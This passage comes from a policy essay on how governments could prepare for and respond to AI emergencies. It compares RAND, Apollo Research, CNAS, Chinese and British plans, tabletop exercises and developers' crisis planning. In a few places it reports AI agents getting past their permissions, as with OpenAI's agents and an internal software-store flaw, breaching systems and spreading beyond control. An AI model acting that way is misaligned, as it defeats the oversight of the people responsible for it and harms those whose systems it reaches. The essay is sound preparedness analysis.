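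The study makes ten recommendations. Officials would regularly interview employees of the leading developers and place inspectors inside the companies, as nuclear regulators do at power stations. A hotline would have staff who can recognise an AI emergency, and a new emergency unit would forecast dangerous abilities and alert national security advisers. The government would also write plans for particular scenarios, decide which "red lines" activate them, and hold regular drills to find faults in the plans.

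The hotline looks like good advice after the Medicare breach, when OpenAI's warning took nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office. The method behind it is weaker, because the researchers both invented the emergencies and judged how the government would cope, and none of their five steps has officials rehearse the response. They would miss gaps they hadn't thought of, such as those that appear when two agencies try to work together outside office hours.

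Somani and colleagues, at RAND, deal only with loss of control. They found that governments and developers have no common framework for analysing it and disagree about which AI abilities could lead to it. Their recommendations therefore begin with a shared definition and criteria for detection, followed by standard tests and better tracking of computing resources. They also want developers to write escalation protocols and train staff to use them. This is the weakest part of the plan, because a developer that writes its own protocol also decides when to involve the government, and has commercial reasons to delay.

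Stix and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to supply the missing definition of loss of control. They reviewed the literature and plotted 12 scenarios by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). From this they defined three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and it costs less than the threshold at which American security agencies treat an event as national. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

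On this scale, the Hugging Face attack was a "deviation". That label might have helped officials keep the attack in proportion, and Stix and colleagues worry about false alarms. But the scale is hard to use during an event, when nobody yet knows the final damage. The middle degree also covers everything from a costly national blackout to a disaster just short of extinction, which would need very different responses.

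Their practical advice avoids predicting what a model can or will do and concentrates on three things that people decide for themselves:

- the deployment context, which is the job an AI system does and the setting in which it does it
- its affordances, which are the resources it could use there
- its permissions, which are what it may do with those resources

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to book appointments. The context is high-stakes if a fault could spread to other hospital systems. The agent's affordances might include the calendar and an email account, and the hospital might permit it to change bookings but not to email anyone outside the hospital. Stix and colleagues would first ask whether the agent needs email at all.

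All of this work takes place before an emergency, but it would also give responders a list of what the agent could reach. The list would be incomplete if the agent had found a way past its permissions, as OpenAI's agents did through a flaw in an internal software store.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), is the proposal most clearly written for the Trump administration. It compares the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan with what the government would need to notice new risks, change policy quickly and respond to incidents. It argues that preparation protects innovation, because one badly handled disaster could set AI back decades, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did to nuclear power.

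CNAS wants contingency plans that let officials act quickly, regular tabletop exercises with companies and non-profits, and a review after each incident. It also wants the United States to discuss real-time incident response with other countries, including adversaries. The plan is least convincing on who would be in charge. CNAS would make CAISI the lead agency for AI risks but also set up a working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council. CAISI has since lost two directors within months, and in June 2026 its parent department decided the matter with an export-control order.

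The table compares the four proposals' main recommendations by the task they would help with. A dash means that none of a proposal's main recommendations deals directly with that task.

| Task | Wasil and colleagues | Somani and colleagues | Stix and colleagues | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Interviews with employees; a hotline | Shared warning criteria; possibly compulsory reports | Monitoring by people and AI | More information from developers; protection for whistleblowers |
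| Evaluate | Forecasts of dangerous abilities | Standard, more reliable tests | Tests before deployment | A well-funded CAISI |
| Check the developer's account | Inspectors inside companies | Validated arguments that a system is safe | — | A plan for compulsory testing if voluntary sharing fails |
| Advise | A unit that alerts security advisers | Escalation protocols | Degrees of loss of control | A White House working group |
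| Act | Written plans with triggers; drills | Fast, flexible containment | Limited permissions; response plans that are easy to enact | Updated playbooks; exercises |
| Recover | — | — | — | A review after each incident |

Recovery gets the least attention. Even CNAS's recommendation is about learning lessons, which doesn't help engineers find the last copies of an agent or hospitals restore their services.

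### AI in China's emergency system

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. Two months later President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines for companies that run generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They also set out what a company should do in each of the four phases of China's emergency system: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

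Chinese officials have already used the four phases in natural disasters and epidemics, so this approach would not require them to invent a chain of command. However, the current AI rules were mostly a response to harmful content and ordinary security problems. A company could look up what to do about a chatbot that someone had tampered with, but would probably find less guidance on an agent that had spread to foreign data centres.

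*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* suggests that regulators fill part of this gap by requiring frontier safety policies, which many AI companies already use. In such a policy, a developer promises to take particular safety measures if its tests show that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Publishing the tests, thresholds and measures would be part of China's first phase, and repeating the tests at set intervals would be part of the second, since a rising score gives early warning.

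In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework in China that offers a template for these policies. It sets "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can stop a model's release.

The proposal covers only the first half of the system. In its own comparison, it is more about fire-resistant building codes than fire escapes. That is a reasonable choice, because officials can do little once a model's weights are public or an agent has spread widely. But it gives Chinese officials little detail on the third phase, response and rescue, which begins when a minister is told of an emergency.

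### Britain's general crisis plan

Britain also relies on a general system. The UK government's *The Amber Book* (2025), heavily revised that April, sets out who does what in any national crisis and is the basis for training staff and planning for particular risks. The government's summary, *The Little Amber Book*, describes three levels: local responders, a lead government department, and COBR, the crisis committee that meets in the Cabinet Office. Higher levels join when a problem needs a national view, while local responders carry on working.

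This arrangement does not suit an AI emergency well. The local fire service can start responding to a flood before central government gets involved, but a stolen model has no local responders, and the first people to act may be a company's engineers in California. The science ministry, once the obvious lead department, no longer exists, so ministers might go straight to COBR, which would save time if they had already decided who would brief it.

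In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). That conclusion seems too strong for the worst cases, because ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act to disconnect a customer from a British data centre. It is more accurate for models that run abroad and for the early stage of a crisis, when ministers might want a developer's test results but could not yet show that there was an emergency.

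In July 2026 the Government Office for Science also published five longer-term scenarios for AI, running to 2030, as Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reported. They range from slower progress than expected to a take-off with large economic effects. Officials can use them to test whether a policy makes sense in more than one future, but they still need instructions for the first night of a crisis. Pressure from outside government is growing too. The Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (2026) came out in December, within days of UK AISI's briefing letter to the prime minister.

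### When a crisis crosses borders

An American company's agent caused the Medicare breach in Australia, and a Chinese company's open-weight model can be on servers in fifty countries within a day. Governments that want to respond together are slow to agree on what to do.

Chatham House, a London think tank, suggests that governments draft agreements in advance and leave them "dormant" until needed. Its example is an American-led plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases, under the Montreal Protocol. Officials had a full draft years before governments were ready to adopt it. A dormant AI agreement might commit its members to exchange test results within a day and to ask hosting sites to remove a dangerous model at the same hour. Unlike those chemicals, AI models will change while a draft is dormant, so an agreement that names procedures and contact points would last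 longer than one that names models or test scores.

Smith and colleagues found that participants in all four of the 2025 RAND exercises about rogue AI agents wanted a private channel to China. At first, participants didn't know who had launched the cyberattack in the scenario. Some wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan in case it was China, but they would need China's help to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI, and they doubted that the United States could do both. A government that wrongly blamed China could start a war over an accident. Participants in one exercise added that the agents might have compromised ordinary phone and internet services, so the channel would need its own secure equipment.

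Stix and colleagues note that experts from several countries agreed on a common description of loss of control over AI at a 2025 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai. Such meetings help people in different countries use the same terms, but scientists can't commit their governments to anything.

Contacts between governments are strongest among their AI testing bodies. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, and ten testing bodies share methods through their international network. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, says the prime minister wants Britain to lead on AI regulation next year. These testing links let specialists compare results, but a minister who needs another country to shut down a data centre immediately has to reach different people. Governments often keep crisis channels secret, so outsiders can't be sure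 which ones exist for AI.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that agreed channels are not enough if nobody knows what the others will do. Other fields have partly solved this problem. The International Health Regulations require countries to report serious outbreaks within a fixed time. Nuclear regulators share a scale for describing accidents, so they don't have to argue about terms during one.

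Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan for the same set of scenarios, listing the trigger, the action and the resources set aside for it. Suppose stolen model weights appear on a public website. The hosting company has promised to remove them when a government asks. The government plans to ask once its testers confirm the danger, but the testers are counting on the developer for help with the model, and the developer plans to say nothing until its lawyers have finished. Each plan looks sensible alone, but together they would leave the weights online for days. The authority could spot this delay in advance by comparing the plans.

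Companies that filed good plans might get lighter regulation or an advantage in bidding for government contracts. They could also put up a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their trigger came. Honest plans would be hard to get because, as Mengesha acknowledges, companies benefit from keeping their intentions vague. Mengesha also acknowledges that a badly chosen trigger either causes false alarms or lets harm build up. The registry would also be a target for spies because it would show exactly how everyone intends to respond.

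### What officials have rehearsed

The first American government exercise on AI took place on 13 June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that CISA gathered more than 50 experts, including people from the three companies. According to SecurityWeek, the four-hour exercise simulated a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. CISA did not publish the scenario's details. A second exercise followed that September, and CISA issued an information-sharing playbook in January 2025.

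RAND has published more than anyone else. Smith and colleagues reported on the exercises about rogue agents. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran a series of exercises about an AI-generated virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a third scenario, which the researchers ran with three European governments, with help from UK AISI and the Canadian research institute Mila.

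| Exercise | Scenario | Participants | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, June 2024 | A cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system | More than 50 experts | Such attacks need a different playbook from ordinary hacks |
| RAND, four sessions from spring 2025 | Rogue AI agents attack vehicles, robots and infrastructure | 50 officials and analysts | The government needs to identify attackers quickly and shut down chosen systems |
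| RAND, ten sessions, published April 2026 | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic, while others race to make similar weapons | 119 officials, analysts and other experts | Better biological surveillance and early warning is the top priority |
| RAND Europe, three sessions, published July 2026 | Criminals use a government-backed model for cyberattacks | 15 to 20 senior officials in each country | Officials need agreed thresholds and their own testers |

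The European scenario was the most realistic. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members whose government had funded a model called FlowGPT, which criminals were now using for large-scale hacking. Acting against the developer meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. In the second round, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer achieved much.

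The officials spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis or a run of ordinary cyberattacks. They had no trustworthy way to test the model and had to rely on what its developer told them. They found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad public warning. The report came out on 1 July 2026, between the dispute over Fable 5 and the launch of Kimi K3, two real cases that raised much the same questions.

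Participants in Shenk and colleagues' pandemic exercises disagreed about whether AI had fundamentally changed biological threats or only made existing ones worse. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them. Disease surveillance is useful whichever side is right, which may help explain why it came first.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation in which participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference. The other simulations mostly lack this ambiguity. Real warnings are more like this than like a briefing in which an expert explains the attack.

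These exercises have involved a few hundred people, many of whom were not officials. In one of the four sessions on rogue agents, 11 of the 12 participants were analysts. RAND designed the sessions to last two hours and need no preparation, which makes them easy to repeat but limits them to first reactions. The World Internet Conference surveyed 24 countries and counted emergency response, reviews after incidents and cross-border exercises among the clearest gaps.

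### The companies' "day after"

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have also privately worked through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many insiders told Axios that they expect a major event within six to 12 months.

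The planning focuses mainly on politics. The companies assume that the public will turn against them and that Democrats in Congress will move fast to shut AI down, so they are trying to educate members of Congress now and to shape the laws that leaders will turn to after a crisis. OpenAI said that it runs preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios and does not treat any of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

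Chatham House's advice also applies domestically. The companies will have their drafts ready when a crisis begins, and a government without its own may end up using theirs. Political planning also does little to stop an AI agent or warn a hospital. The companies may well hold technical drills that they don't discuss with reporters. Officials could ask to attend one, since they would learn more about a developer's readiness from a drill than from a written policy.

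### Do exercises make governments readier?

Pandemic planning is a discouraging example. In October 2016 British officials simulated a severe influenza outbreak in a three-day exercise called Cygnus. Public Health England concluded in its report that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and cited problems such as the strain on social care. Care homes were later among the places COVID-19 hit hardest. An American exercise in 2019, Crimson Contagion, revealed confusion over which agency was in charge, which recurred in 2020.

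Both exercises found weaknesses, but the government did not fix enough of them in time. The Institute for Government later found that Britain was still at risk of repeating the experience. An update to the national resilience strategy was late, and people the Institute interviewed suggested that senior officials had not made the work a priority. The Institute recommended making the top civil servant in each department explicitly responsible for contingency planning, with a stronger Cabinet Office unit to check the results. An AI exercise needs the same follow-up. If the officials who play FlowGPT's government ask for independent testers, somebody should have to report six months later on how many the government has hired.

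The published AI exercises can't show whether the things participants asked for would have helped. People who are short of information ask for more of it, but they may make the same decision when they get it. Smith and colleagues planned to address this by rerunning their scenario with changes, such as letting participants identify the attacker quickly. A government could test escalation thresholds in a similar way by giving only half of its groups a one-page list of thresholds, then comparing how long each group takes to decide and whether the decision suits the facts. With only a few groups, the difference would have to be large to mean much.

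A discussion also can't show whether equipment works. That takes practical drills, such as timing how long a cloud company needs to disconnect a test facility when only the night staff are on duty.

### Planning for the wrong crisis

Sceptics can fairly point out that Britain's influenza plan did not suit COVID-19, and that AI changes faster than viruses do. The events of 2026 also support their case, since none of these exercises involved a company discovering its agent's break-in weeks later and emailing a public inbox, or a government ordering a shutdown over a jailbreak whose seriousness experts dispute.

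Mengesha argues that officials should stop trying to predict the crisis and instead use a method called robust decision making, in which analysts test each possible preparation against hundreds of imagined futures and keep those that work in many of them. If officials settle on a forecast first, people who disagree about it can't agree on a plan, or they agree on one that fails if the forecast is wrong.

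The real cases of 2026 allow a rough version of this test. A staffed contact line that companies knew about would probably have shortened the delay in the Medicare case and prevented the argument over whether officials could reach Anthropic's chief executive. If both OpenAI and Hugging Face had reported to it, its staff might also have connected the two companies' halves of the July attack sooner. Independent testers on call would have helped with Fable 5 and did help with Kimi K3. A plan to shut down the internet would not have helped in any of these cases.

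The objection applies strongly to detailed scripts but very little to phone numbers, trained people and machines that are ready to use. It also suggests that exercises should change the scenario halfway through. For example, a team that has prepared for a theft of model weights should sometimes be told that the developer instead published them by mistake.

### Does preparing for failure weaken prevention?

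The other objection is that work on emergency response takes time away from prevention. This matters most for the worst cases. If nobody can recall stolen weights or remove an AI system that has spread around the world, good security would help far more than a good emergency plan.

Mengesha agrees that prevention should get most of the investment against existential risks, but even very reliable prevention sometimes fails. If safeguards stop each dangerous event with 99% reliability, and 100 independent events occur over several years, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Raising the reliability to 99.9% would cut that chance to about 10%, but this may be very expensive, while a basic response team is cheap. The next pound could therefore do more good if spent on response, even if most of the earlier spending should have gone to prevention.

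Training would also take little time. If the 26 people needed for a weekend's response trained together for one day every three months, they would spend a combined 104 working days a year, about half of one person's job. UK AISI could spare that without cancelling many evaluations. The burden would be heavier for the American testing centre, which would have to send its whole staff.

Much of the work of preparing for emergencies also helps prevent them. An inspector working inside a developer may spot a problem before it becomes an emergency, and a drill that exposes an unprotected server gives engineers a reason to protect it. The objection to emergency planning is more serious when a developer uses a government's plan to justify taking risks, for example by arguing that it can release a model early because officials could always order a withdrawal. Officials can respond by asking the developer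 to demonstrate the withdrawal first, though this is impossible for an open-weight model.
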